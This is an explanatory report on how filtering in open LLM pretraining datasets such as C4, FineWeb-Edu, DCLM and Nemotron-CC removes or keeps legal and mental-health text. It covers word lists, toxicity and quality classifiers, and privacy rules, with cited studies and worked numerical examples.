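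Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, assembled about eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. The collection's roughly 6.7 million US cases come from Court Listener and the Caselaw Access Project, a digitised archive of American decisions. Court Listener covers the US Supreme Court, state supreme courts and federal appeal, district and bankruptcy courts. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) reports that Court Listener's text needed further work to correct scanning errors and remove boilerplate. Kandpal and colleagues compare their collection with KL3M, a three-terabyte set made up almost entirely of government documents because its developers rejected a licence that Wikipedia and many other websites use.

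None of the six sources in Olmo 3's pretraining mixture is a legal collection, so law has to come mainly from web pages and the institute's academic PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues started with 238 million PDFs. They removed non-English files, spam, near-copies and documents with private information, then any document that was more than 30% tables or 20% numbers. The limits on tables and numbers could exclude clinical trial reports and sentencing tables. The PDFs make up 13.6% of the mixture, second only to web pages.

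Collections from other legal systems exist but are much smaller. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a Turkish collection of 112.7 billion tokens, which mixes legal and academic text with general web pages. Its developers had to repair text that faulty scanning had scattered. Their cleaning reduced 132.6 million documents to 72.2 million.

| Collection | Contents and size | Jurisdiction | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
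| Caselaw Access Project | 40 million pages of court decisions | US, federal and state | About 365 years |
| Court Listener, as used in the Common Pile | 900,000 cases from 479 courts | US | Collected in 2024 |
| GovInfo and Regulations.gov | Government publications and agency rules | US, federal | Collected in 2024 |
| Hansard | Parliamentary debates | UK | Commons from 1918, Lords from 1999 |
| PubMed Central, as used in the Common Pile | Openly licensed biomedical papers | US archive of journal articles | Collected in 2024 |
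| Olmo 3 PDFs | 101 million documents, 972 billion tokens | English only | Crawled up to December 2024 |
| Mecellem | Legal, academic and web text, 112.7 billion tokens | Turkey | Published in 2026 |

### Whose law and whose medicine

Copyright explains much of the American bias. Text written by US federal employees is in the public domain and American court opinions are free to copy, while many other governments keep some rights over their publications. The court decisions that Kandpal and colleagues collected are all in the public domain and all American. The UK text consists of parliamentary debates, which record what politicians said about a bill and are a poor guide to the law as passed.

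The US and England have common-law systems, in which earlier judgments bind later courts. France, Germany and Turkey have civil-law systems, in which courts rely mainly on written codes. A model that learns law from these collections is therefore trained on far more reasoning from precedent than from codes. It could answer a question about a tenancy in Lyon in a way that fits Ohio law better than French law.

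Even for the United States, the Common Pile's government and legal sources include state court decisions but no collection of state statutes, although state law governs most evictions and most compulsory psychiatric treatment. Those statutes have to come from the general web, where the layout rules apply. The decisions only partly make up for this. Most eviction cases end without a published opinion, so the tenant from the advice forum would find few cases like their own. Many older opinions also apply outdated law or use terms for mental illness that doctors have abandoned.

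The medical text is just as specialised. PubMed Central contains research papers, which suit questions about how well a drug worked in a trial but are less useful for questions about what a first therapy session is like or how to tell an employer about a diagnosis. The archive covers all of biomedicine, so its size is a poor guide to how much psychiatry a model is trained on. Other medical collections, such as TheBlueScrubs, consist of pages selected from the web, which can include writing for patients.

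Tests by Kandpal and colleagues suggest that training on collections like these may leave a model with weaker common sense. They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from several datasets. The model trained on their own collection beat the one trained on FineWeb on ARC and MMLU, which test school and academic knowledge, but did much worse on three tests of everyday common sense. They suggest that this is because the collection lacks relevant text, and they name personal blogs among the kinds of writing it contains little of. The collection also has little writing by patients. Its forum text comes from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites that includes one for law, and from discussions among programmers.

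### Privacy law and sealed records

Clinical notes would fill part of this gap, but privacy law keeps most of them out of open training sets. In the US, the HIPAA Privacy Rule bars hospitals, clinicians and insurers from releasing identifiable records for most purposes without the patient's permission. They may share records after removing 18 kinds of identifier, or after an expert has judged the risk of identification to be very small. Therapists' separate notes on counselling sessions have extra protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing health data unless one of its listed exceptions applies. HIPAA does not restrict what patients publish about themselves, so their experiences reach models mainly through blogs and forums, and that text has to pass every filter on the web route.

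Courts publish many of their decisions but withhold others. They commonly seal juvenile and adoption files, and many US states keep hearings on compulsory psychiatric treatment confidential. Models learn about such cases mostly from published appeals, which often replace names with initials and concern cases someone had the means to contest. Federal court rules also require filers to shorten Social Security numbers and identify children only by their initials.

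Developers add privacy filters of their own. For the Olmo 3 PDFs, Ettinger and colleagues had one language model read each document's first page for sensitive details, such as government identity numbers or medical information linked to a named person. A second model read the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document. The researchers kept types meant for the public, such as conference papers, and removed private ones, such as bank statements. This removed 4.9% of the documents. The filter should keep a published judgment that discusses someone's diagnosis and remove a hospital discharge letter. The test is harder to apply to a patient's statement to a public inquiry, which looks private even though the patient meant people to read it. The filter could also miss a document with private details only on later pages.

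Kandpal and colleagues took a simpler approach, using text patterns to find email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses and replace them with placeholders. These patterns cannot distinguish a patient's home number from a suicide helpline, so they can remove the helpline number from a page about getting help.

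## Word lists and toxicity classifiers on pages about suicide, abuse and crime

A harm filter can remove a page that has passed every layout rule. The most common harm filters respond much more to the words on a page than to the writer's purpose, so they can remove judgments in rape cases, advice for people who feel suicidal and survivors' accounts of abuse, all of which have to describe harm.

### How the two kinds of filter work

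The simpler kind of filter is a word list. C4's developers used the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words". As Dodge, Sap and colleagues explain in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, the list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions. Wrongly blocking a suggestion does very little harm, because users can type the word themselves, but a false match in C4 removes the whole page.

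A toxicity classifier gives each text a probability of being toxic, and developers drop texts that score above a threshold. Parmar and colleagues trained their classifier on 320,000 examples from two public datasets released by Jigsaw, a Google unit. In these datasets, people rated comments from Wikipedia discussion pages and news websites for obscenity, threats, insults and hatred of particular groups. In online comments, "kill" and "rape" often appear in threats, so a classifier learns to treat them as signs of toxicity. The training data probably include few statutes or clinical guidelines that use the same words neutrally.

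The invented examples below show how both methods can go wrong. C4's word list includes "sex" and "nude". The last column contains untested predictions based on how these classifiers learn.

| Invented text | Listed word | Likely toxicity score |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment: "The defendant had sex with the complainant after she told him to stop." | "sex" | Medium: formal wording, but about sexual violence |
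| Suicide-prevention page: "If you want to kill yourself, call us now. Losing interest in food or sex can be a sign of depression." | "sex" | High: "kill yourself" is common in online abuse |
| Survivor's account: "He called me a worthless idiot and threatened to send my boss nude photos." | "nude" | High: quotes an insult and reports a threat |
| Message from an abusive partner: "Everyone would be better off without you." | None | Low: no swearing, insult or explicit threat |

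The word list would remove the first three texts and keep the only one meant to hurt someone. A classifier might do slightly better on the judgment but could easily make the same mistake on the other three.

A filter that removes any page containing a listed word is more likely to remove long legal documents. If each word on a page has an independent probability *p* of being on the list, a page of *n* words passes with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one listed word per 10,000, a 500-word page has a 95% chance of passing and a 10,000-word judgment has a 37% chance. Listed words tend to occur together on real pages, so the actual probabilities differ, but a longer page is still more likely to contain one. A classifier can also remove more long pages if developers split each page into pieces and use the highest score.

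### The pages that C4's word list removed

The Allen Institute hosts C4 in versions with and without the word-list step, so the effect of the list is easy to measure.

| | Without the word list | With the word list | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages | 395 million | 365 million | 30 million (8%) |
| Tokens | 198 billion | 156 billion | 42 billion (21%) |

The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that were kept. This fits the argument about length, although long erotic stories could account for part of the difference.

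Dodge and colleagues used an algorithm to sort a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, containing 31% of the sample, were largely sexual. Others covered science, medicine and health, legal and political documents, religion, gaming and infant care. Some consisted of hate speech, which the developers presumably wanted to remove.

Dodge and colleagues give no separate share for the health or legal clusters, or for mental health, which would be only part of any health cluster. The 34 clusters that were not mainly sexual held 69% of the sample, an average of about 2% each. A health or legal cluster of that size would represent around 600,000 removed pages, but cluster sizes can vary a lot.

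T5, the model for which C4 was built, got its English vocabulary from the filtered text. Because "sex" was missing from that text, T5 splits the word into "s" and "ex".

These results come from one April 2019 snapshot and one especially blunt rule. Dodge and colleagues advised developers against using word lists this way, and many later pipelines have used classifiers or blocklists of adult websites instead.

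### High quality and high toxicity

Before using their toxicity classifier in their audit of Common Crawl, Parmar and colleagues compared it with Perspective API, Jigsaw's toxicity-scoring service, on 50,000 web pages. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.8. The researchers also had people rate 500 pages. When a page that people considered toxic was paired with one that they did not, the classifier scored the toxic page higher about 83% of the time, and Perspective API about 85%. Both tools could therefore still make many errors on difficult pages.

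In the audit, the label Sensitive Subjects had the third-highest share of high-quality pages of any subject, yet the toxicity classifier flagged it as highly toxic. The label consists mostly of news articles and may include some pages about suicide. A second classifier scored quality, and the people who labelled its training pages were told to mark any toxic text as low quality. The two classifiers therefore seem to differ in what they treat as toxic, unless the high-quality pages and the toxic ones are mostly different pages within the label. Parmar and colleagues concluded that toxicity filters can remove good text.

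The Adult and Online Communities categories had the highest proportions of toxic pages. The tenant's thread and many support forums could plausibly be labeled Online Communities. The researchers collected Reddit conversations for their own training data and removed any that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or higher. Reddit has large forums for legal advice and for people with depression, but the researchers do not report how many conversations from those forums they removed.

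They also tested whether toxicity scores could help them choose a mixture. They trained two-billion-parameter models on 165 billion tokens from five snapshots and averaged the models' scores on six general benchmarks.

| How the researchers sampled pages | Average score |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the size of each snapshot | 56.81 |
| By toxicity group within each snapshot | 53.62 |
| By toxicity group across all snapshots | 54.99 |

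The researchers kept every group of pages and gave each equal weight, as far as they could without using any page more than twice. Most web pages have low toxicity scores, so this probably raised the share of toxic text, and training on too much of it could explain the models' lower scores. The result is therefore not evidence that deleting toxic pages harms models.

By contrast, in another test in the same study, the average score rose from 54.90 to 55.63 when the researchers selected pages whose wording resembled a set of high-quality, low-toxicity examples. The selection favoured both quality and low toxicity, so the test does not separate their effects. None of the six benchmarks measures knowledge of law or mental health.

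### Separating discussion from promotion

One way to keep the suicide-prevention page in the training data is to give the classifier a separate category for pages like it. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Microsoft researchers, proposes three labels. Safe pages have nothing to do with a harm, Topical pages discuss it, and Toxic pages promote it or help people do it. Each page gets a separate label for each of five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm.

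For self-inflicted harm, Topical pages include recovery programmes, clinical guidelines on eating disorders and resources for addiction treatment. The example page belongs to a suicide-prevention association. Toxic pages include text that romanticises suicide methods, communities that encourage anorexia, and instructions for substance abuse. Removing only the Toxic pages should leave the clinical ones in the dataset.

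First-person accounts are harder to classify, because someone who writes about wanting to die is neither offering treatment advice nor encouraging suicide. Among the pages labelled Toxic for self-inflicted harm, 91% concerned extreme dieting or thoughts of suicide. Mendu and colleagues do not report how many of those pages encouraged suicide and how many were written by people in distress.

The researchers wrote a long prompt that tells GPT-4o how to apply the labels, and compared its labels with those of two experts on 491 pages. Across all kinds of harm, the experts agreed with 87% of GPT-4o's Toxic labels, and GPT-4o found 79% of the pages the experts labeled Toxic. For Perspective API, the figures on the same pages were 80% and 51%.

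For self-inflicted harm, the prompt had a precision of only 59% and a recall of 83%. The test set had just 12 toxic pages of this kind, so these figures match 10 pages found, 2 missed and 7 harmless pages wrongly flagged. That rate of false alarms is worrying for a filter that might handle suicide-prevention pages, but classifying a few pages differently would change it considerably.

Mendu and colleagues then trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, on about 253,000 pages they had labelled using the prompt. Its F1 for toxic text was 0.85 overall and 0.88 for self-inflicted harm. These scores measure agreement with the prompt's labels rather than with human labels. HarmFormer also reads only 1,024 tokens, so it cannot take in the full text of most court judgments.

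Many of HarmFormer's false alarms were on pages that describe a hateful or violent incident without defending it. News reports of crimes and many criminal judgments fit this description. For hate and violence, the classifier's precision was only 0.59, even when measured against the prompt's labels.

The researchers also used the prompt to label a million pages from each of three collections. The table gives the share of pages with each label.

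| Collection | Self-inflicted harm: Topical | Self-inflicted harm: Toxic | Illegal activities: Topical | Illegal activities: Toxic | All harms: Topical | All harms: Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| C4 | 0.7% | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.7% | 6.8% | 2.1% |
| FineWeb | 1.3% | 1.6% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 3.9% |

Topical text is more common in the filtered collections than in the raw archive, partly because filtering removes many shopping pages, which raises the share of almost everything else. Mendu and colleagues used Parmar and colleagues' domain classifier and found that C4 and FineWeb also have higher shares of news, health and law than Common Crawl.

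Filtering can remove pages on a topic even when their share of the dataset grows. C4's developers started with about 1.1 billion English pages and kept 365 million. If the shares in the table applied to those totals, C4's rules would have kept 58% of the topical pages on self-inflicted harm (about 2.6 million of 4.4 million) and 15% of the toxic ones (1.5 million of 9.9 million), compared with 33% of pages overall.

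This calculation is very rough because it combines rounded shares with page counts from another study, relies on the prompt's imperfect labels, and measures all of C4's rules together. Still, it gives some reason to doubt that C4 lost most of its pages on suicide prevention and recovery. Self-inflicted harm is also a much narrower topic than mental health, since it excludes most writing about conditions such as anxiety or bipolar disorder.

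None of these studies directly counts the mental-health pages that a harm filter removes, but the two public versions of C4 provide the data for a count. A researcher could take a sample of the 30 million pages missing from one version, identify those about mental health, and sort them into clinical advice, first-person accounts, and pages that encourage self-harm.

### Filters that disagree

The amount of text lost depends heavily on the filter. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets, then ran seven filters on samples from an August 2024 snapshot. They looked only at text that named a person they could identify, and measured the share of those mentions that each filter removed. The ranges below cover four groups of people, defined by gender and origin.

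| Filter | Type | Mentions removed |
|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | Word list | 1.6–4.2% |
| Hatebase | Word list | 0.4–0.9% |
| Perspective API | Toxicity classifier | 0.11–0.13% |
| Profanity-check | Toxicity classifier | 0.21–0.89% |
| Dolma's fastText classifier | Toxicity classifier | 0.3–0.9% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | Quality classifier | 11.2–17.2% |
| Similarity to pages popular on Reddit | Quality classifier | 33.1–44.6% |

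C4's word list removed more sentences than any of the toxicity classifiers, even though the researchers applied it to one sentence at a time. C4's own rule would have removed the whole page whenever one sentence contained a listed word. The classifiers' rates were low partly because the researchers counted only sentences that scored at least 0.8 on Perspective API and Profanity-check.

The most frequent matches for C4's word list were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude", while those for Hatebase, a list of terms associated with hate speech, included "slave", "blacks" and "married to". A sentence in a divorce judgment such as "She was married to the respondent for nine years" would therefore fail the Hatebase filter, as would sentences containing "slave" in a judgment about human trafficking.

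Filters built for the same purpose often disagree. Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, and Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of those, though it flagged 2,155 sentences in total. Whether a survivor's account ends up in a model's training data could therefore depend on which filter the developer chose.

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that text quality is a poor stand-in for safety, so a quality classifier can't replace a harm filter. The quality classifier based on Wikipedia kept more than 90% of the sentences that the harm filters had flagged, and the one based on Reddit kept 69%. Both removed flagged sentences at a lower rate than other sentences. These results suggest that a lot of flagged text is ordinary, well-written prose.

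In a follow-up study, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) gave two linguistics students 500 sentences from Common Crawl and asked what harm could come from keeping or removing each one. The students would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that at least one of four pretraining filters had flagged. This figure probably overstates the filters' error rate on web text in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. The students agreed with each other only moderately (0.46 after correction for chance).

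The most common reason for keeping a sentence, given 76 times, was that it contained practical information. Another 16 sentences were kept as first-person testimony. Dolma's classifier had flagged a sentence about scraping rough skin to examine a wart, and one student objected that removing it would take health information away from people with warts. Stranisci and colleagues also found that the filters flagged mentions of some groups, such as transgender people, more often than others.

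### What the filters achieve

The main argument for harm filters is that models reproduce what they are trained on. Parmar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which removing highly toxic text from the training data made models' output less toxic but also weakened other abilities. Mendu and colleagues had six models continue passages from web pages, and 26.7% of the continuations were toxic when classified with their prompt. When a passage about self-inflicted harm was not itself toxic, the models still produced a toxic continuation 14.8% of the time, the highest rate for any of the five harms. The models had not had the later training that makes chatbots refuse harmful requests. Mendu and colleagues did not test whether training on filtered text would lower the rate.

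Filtering seems to work best against specialised knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models trained without text related to biological threats lacked that knowledge and were hard to retrain for misuse. Filtering did not seem to give the same lasting protection against toxic language or willingness to attempt harmful requests. The researchers suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to help with a biological weapon but not to be abusive.

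If they are right, filters might make a model less able to give detailed instructions for self-harm but would do less to stop it from encouraging a suicidal user to act. Even the first benefit could be hard to get without losing medical text, because a page that warns doctors about a drug's dangerous dose contains some of the same facts as a page that promotes an overdose.

Removing toxic text from training data can also leave a model worse at recognising it, according to earlier work cited in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). A model trained on few accounts of abusive relationships might miss the pattern when someone describes a partner's threats and asks whether they amount to abuse. Later training could make up for some of the loss.

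Current filters are fairly general. The developers of Beam, a language model, removed sexual and other "not safe for work" content, along with sensitive personal information, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). They plan to add detection for individual harms, which could help separate text about preventing suicide from text that encourages it, provided they test it on both.

Developers can also rewrite harmful pages instead of deleting them. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) found that toxic text remains in most training sets even after filtering by word list and web address, and that rephrasing pages or adding context greatly reduced the harmful content. A rewritten judgment could keep the facts and legal reasoning without the graphic detail. A rewritten survivor's account would lose more, because it would no longer be in the survivor's own words.

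## How quality classifiers score a page

Developers discard most of the text that passes the layout rules and harm filters because its quality scores are too low. FineWeb-Edu contains about 9% of FineWeb's text, and DCLM's developers kept the top 10% of the pages they scored. The two classifiers calculate scores in similar ways, but FineWeb-Edu's developers designed theirs to find pages that resemble school lessons, while DCLM's developers designed theirs to find pages that resemble helpful answers to questions.

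### FineWeb-Edu and the school curriculum

Penedo and colleagues had their teacher model build up each page's score from five criteria, worth one point each. In shortened form, a page earns a point if it:

- has some basic information relevant to education, even among advertisements;
- covers matters that bear on education, even if superficially or in a disorganised way;
- is coherent, suits educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula;
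- is highly useful for teaching at grade-school level or below, like a textbook chapter with exercises;
- is outstanding for teaching at that level, with detailed reasoning and nothing complex.

The researchers aimed at school level so that the teacher model would not favour highly technical pages such as research paper abstracts.

With a threshold of 3, the criterion on school curricula often decides whether a page stays. Few schools teach eviction procedure or the treatment of bipolar disorder, so a clear and accurate page about either could easily get two points and fail. According to *GneissWeb*, a threshold of 2 would keep 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, which means about 27% of FineWeb scored exactly 2. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance between performance on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks and performance on others such as HellaSwag.

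Developers still use this method. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) describes a German dataset whose developers had a newer Llama model score 500,000 pages with the same prompt. They also trained classifiers for coherence and information value, with separate prompts. A clinical guideline might score well on information value even if schools wouldn't use it.

### DCLM and the helpful answer

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, trained a fastText classifier without asking a teacher model to score pages. The classifier learned to distinguish 200,000 positive examples from 200,000 web pages drawn at random from a collection that had already passed layout rules. Half of the positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a set of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4 for training chatbots. The other half came from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask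 for simple explanations of complicated things. The researchers kept only threads with at least three comments and a well-rated answer, then joined each question to its top-voted answer.

The classifier learns to distinguish forum explanations and chatbot answers from the rest of the web. It is trained to give random web pages low scores, although nobody judged those pages to be bad and some may be excellent clinical guidelines or accurate guides to tenancy law.

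The classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Each has a learned weight, positive if it is typical of the positive examples and negative if it is typical of ordinary web pages. In simplified form, the score of a page with *n* words and word pairs is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ) / *n*

Here *z* is the average weight, and the formula turns it into the probability that the page is a positive example. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also adds up weighted numbers, but its embedding model takes word order into account.

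The table applies the formula to two very short passages, "The tenant shall vacate" and "Depression means feeling hopeless". All the weights are invented.

| Legal passage | Weight | Mental-health passage | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0 | depression | 0.3 |
| tenant | −0.2 | means | 1.2 |
| shall | −0.9 | feeling | 0.1 |
| vacate | −0.3 | hopeless | −0.2 |
| the tenant | −0.1 | depression means | 1.0 |
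| tenant shall | −0.6 | means feeling | 0.6 |
| shall vacate | −0.7 | feeling hopeless | −0.2 |
| **Average (*z*)** | **−0.4** | **Average (*z*)** | **0.4** |
| **Score** | **0.40** | **Score** | **0.60** |

Most of the difference in this example comes from "shall", which is typical of statutes, and "means", which is typical of explanations, and little comes from the subject. Suppose the second passage were "I am feeling hopeless", with invented weights of −0.8 for "I", −0.3 for "am", −0.5 for "I am" and −0.2 for "am feeling". The average would drop to −0.3 and the score to 0.43, although the passage describes the same feeling. The formula also doesn't measure accuracy, so an explainer that gives the wrong notice period for an eviction would score about the same as one that gives the right period.

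Because *z* is an average, one clear explanation has little effect on its value for a long page. A 200-word summary at the top of a 10,000-word judgment makes up only 2% of the words.

The filter keeps the highest-scoring 10% of pages rather than every page above a fixed score, so a page that scores 0.60 is kept if fewer than 10% of pages score higher and removed otherwise. Li and colleagues compared several versions of the filter by training models with 7 billion parameters and averaging their results on 22 benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is a perfect score.

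| Positive examples | Pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 15% | 39.8 |
| OpenHermes and Explain Like I'm Five | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, books and other web pages | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia alone | 10% | 35.7 |

The choice of positive examples mattered more than the threshold. Adding word pairs to single words raised the score only from 40.0 to 41.0. In tests with smaller models, this simple classifier beat six other methods, including asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training.

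### Combining several classifiers

Developers can use more than one idea of quality. At NVIDIA, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) combined three classifiers in *Nemotron-CC*. They had two large models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-340B, rate the educational value of the same pages that Penedo and colleagues had used, and trained a small classifier on each set of ratings. The third classifier came from DCLM. They left out FineWeb-Edu's classifier because of the licence on the Llama model that had labelled that classifier's training pages.

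Each of the three classifiers ranks all the pages and divides them into 20 equal groups, numbered from 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three group numbers. If a patient's blog gets 4 and 6 from the educational classifiers and 18 from DCLM's, its final score is 18, whereas an average would be about 9. A statute that gets 5, 6 and 7 scores only 7.

The researchers then trained models on text from each group and used their benchmark results to merge the 20 groups into five quality levels. In a test on 13 snapshots, the three classifiers combined rated 25% of the text as high quality, while each classifier alone rated between 9% and 14% as high quality. Models trained on the larger selection did slightly better on average than models trained on any single classifier's selection.

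The gain in volume is so large because classifiers rate different pages as high quality. Su and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu's classifier with DCLM's on a 2021 snapshot. At least one classifier rated 11.4 million pages as high quality, but only 10% of those pages got that rating from both. DCLM's classifier gave a high rating to only 22% of the pages that FineWeb-Edu's rated highly.

The websites with the most highly rated pages differ too. Only 368 websites, including the American Bar Association's, are in both classifiers' top 1,000. The American Academy of Family Physicians is only on FineWeb-Edu's list, and ADDitude, a magazine about attention deficit disorder, is only on DCLM's. FineWeb-Edu's list also includes a website whose name suggests a discount shoe shop, so a highly rated page is not always educational.

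LiveJournal, which hosts personal diaries, came third on DCLM's list with about 36,500 pages but was not in FineWeb-Edu's top 20. The National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, ranked high on both lists, with about 10,600 pages on FineWeb-Edu's and 9,100 on DCLM's. Both lists rank websites by number of pages, so a site can rank high simply because it is very large. The counts still suggest that DCLM's classifier rates personal writing more favorably than FineWeb-Edu's does.

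An ensemble reduces the bias of a single classifier, but only for pages that at least one member scores highly. Two of the three classifiers in Nemotron-CC measure educational value and the third detects helpful answers, but none was trained to recognise a reliable statute or an honest account of an illness.

Su and colleagues found that layout rules and a related filter had removed 18% of the text that FineWeb-Edu's classifier rated highly, so they stopped applying them to high-quality pages. Legal text can therefore keep its numbered clauses if it scores highly, but a low-scoring statute must still pass the rules and the filter.

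Su and colleagues also had a language model rewrite pages from the lowest quality level in the style of Wikipedia, which turned 403 billion tokens into 336 billion. Rewriting keeps some of the information in low-scoring pages, but the researchers did not check the new text for accuracy. A paraphrase of a statute that changes "may" to "must" turns a permission into a requirement. Before rewriting, they discarded any line of more than 512 tokens, and paragraphs in judgments can be longer than that.

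### What the score measures

Classifiers that agree more with human raters do not always select better training text. Li and colleagues asked 16 graduate students and professors in AI to judge whether 499 pages would be useful for training. Each page had three raters, who agreed with one another 71% of the time on average. The method that asked a language model about each page matched their judgments best, at about 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it produced a worse training set than several fastText classifiers that scored about 0.73. The fastText classifiers that produced the best and worst training sets matched the raters about equally well.

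The researchers suggest that people may choose too narrow a range of pages. Their results also show that "quality" in this field mostly means usefulness for a set of benchmarks, which is different from the accuracy a lawyer or psychiatrist might judge the same pages for.

In *The Data-Quality Illusion* (2025), Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, most of them at Apple, examined the usual explanation for why these filters work, which is that they find web pages resembling the positive examples. They tried several sets of positive examples, including chatbot answers, scientific writing, DCLM's combination and ARC-Easy, a benchmark of school science questions. For each set, they trained a classifier to separate its texts from ordinary web pages, then trained models with 350 million parameters on different fractions of the highest-scoring pages, without repeating any text. They measured each model's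 accuracy on ARC-Easy and its loss on the positive examples.

Accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter, as it should if the usual explanation is right. But for every set except ARC-Easy itself, loss on the positive examples fell at first and then rose again, when it should have kept falling. With the scientific writing and one set of chatbot answers, strict filtering could leave a model worse at predicting the positive examples than a model trained on the unfiltered web.

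Their explanation follows from what this kind of classifier computes. An ideal classifier trained on equal numbers of positive examples and web pages gives page *x* the score

*s*(*x*) = *p*₊(*x*) / (*p*₊(*x*) + *p*₀(*x*))

where *p*₊(*x*) is how likely such a page is among the positive examples and *p*₀(*x*) is how likely it is on the web. The score depends on the ratio of the two. To take invented numbers, suppose that step-by-step answers make up 20% of the positive examples and 1% of the web, while plain narrative makes up 30% of both. Step-by-step answers score 0.20 / 0.21, or 0.95, and narrative scores 0.5. A strict filter keeps the answers and drops the narrative, even though narrative is more common among the positive examples. The model then gets worse at predicting narrative, and its average loss on the positive examples can rise.

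Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing the scientific writing into ten parts by classifier score. As the filter became stricter, loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The highest-scoring parts were also closer to the benchmark questions, which explains how accuracy could rise at the same time. The researchers conclude that such filters work mainly by removing typical web text, and that the scores measure fit with benchmarks better than general quality.

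The formula applies directly to DCLM's classifier, but not to FineWeb-Edu's, which was trained to copy another model's ratings. The models were also small, and most of the results come from one benchmark. Still, Penedo and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they compared a model trained on FineWeb-Edu with one trained on all of FineWeb. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. The FineWeb-Edu model had lower perplexity on research papers (10.2 against 12.2) but higher perplexity on a broad sample of Reddit (29.9 against 23.8). The papers and forums covered all subjects, so the figures for law or mental health could differ.

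Nait Saada and colleagues also tested whether training on cleaner text makes models better at predicting messier text. It often did when they damaged web pages by scrambling the order of their tokens, but they found no such general pattern when they sorted pages by classifier score. So it would be unsafe to assume that a model trained on polished explanations of depression will also understand the way patients describe it.

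Classifiers can also learn features that have nothing to do with quality. One set of chatbot answers was shorter than typical web pages, and the classifier trained on it gave higher scores to short pages. Adjusting the length of the positive examples did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the length of the web pages. Such a filter would give lower scores to long documents such as full court judgments and detailed clinical guidelines. The classifier trained on scientific writing did not have the bias.

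### Raising a score by changing the style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, measured how much style affects educational scores. They took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite each one in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep every fact, add nothing new and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions of each page with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the two educational classifiers from Nemotron-CC.

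| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nemotron-CC, Mixtral ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | Over 7% |
| Nemotron-CC, Nemotron ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's summary gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps around 9% of the text.

A single page's score can change far more than the average. Rewriting raised a chatty review of a chocolate-flavoured tea from 0.52 to 2.76, which rounds to 3 and passes FineWeb-Edu's threshold. The rewritten version has a heading and refers to the reviewer as "a user", but it is still only about the tea. A blogger's invitation to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79. The score of a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, hardly changed. The researchers also sampled pages from 26 subjects, and the average score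 rose in all of them.

Some of this increase may be legitimate, because the scoring prompt rewards coherent and clear writing, and rewriting can make a muddled page easier to follow. The rewriting model also did not always follow its instructions. It ended the binary-code lesson with a new sentence calling the lesson ideal for educators, which could raise its score. But neither explains why a tea review passes as educational.

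Part of the problem comes from the teacher model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had master's students score 100 pages using the same criteria, with three students per page. Their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model similar to the one used for FineWeb-Edu. The researchers picked pages whose scores changed most after rewriting, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

The embedding model behind all three educational classifiers can process only 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, far fewer than WebOrganizer's classifiers can. In a judgment, the first 400 words may be little more than the names of the parties, their lawyers and the court. In a clinical guideline, they may be a list of committee members.

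### A statute, an explainer, a guideline and a diary

None of these studies reports separate scores for statutes, legal explainers, clinical guidelines or patients' diaries, so the predictions below are inferred from how the classifiers work. Anyone with the published classifiers could test them.

A statute probably scores low with both classifiers. It states rules without explaining them, so it is unlikely to earn FineWeb-Edu's point for introducing concepts from school. Its wording is also unlike a chatbot's answer. Statutes are rare on the web, but the ratio formula still gives them a low score if they are even rarer among the positive examples. To use invented figures, if statutes made up 0.1% of the web and 0.01% of the positive examples, a statute would score about 0.09.

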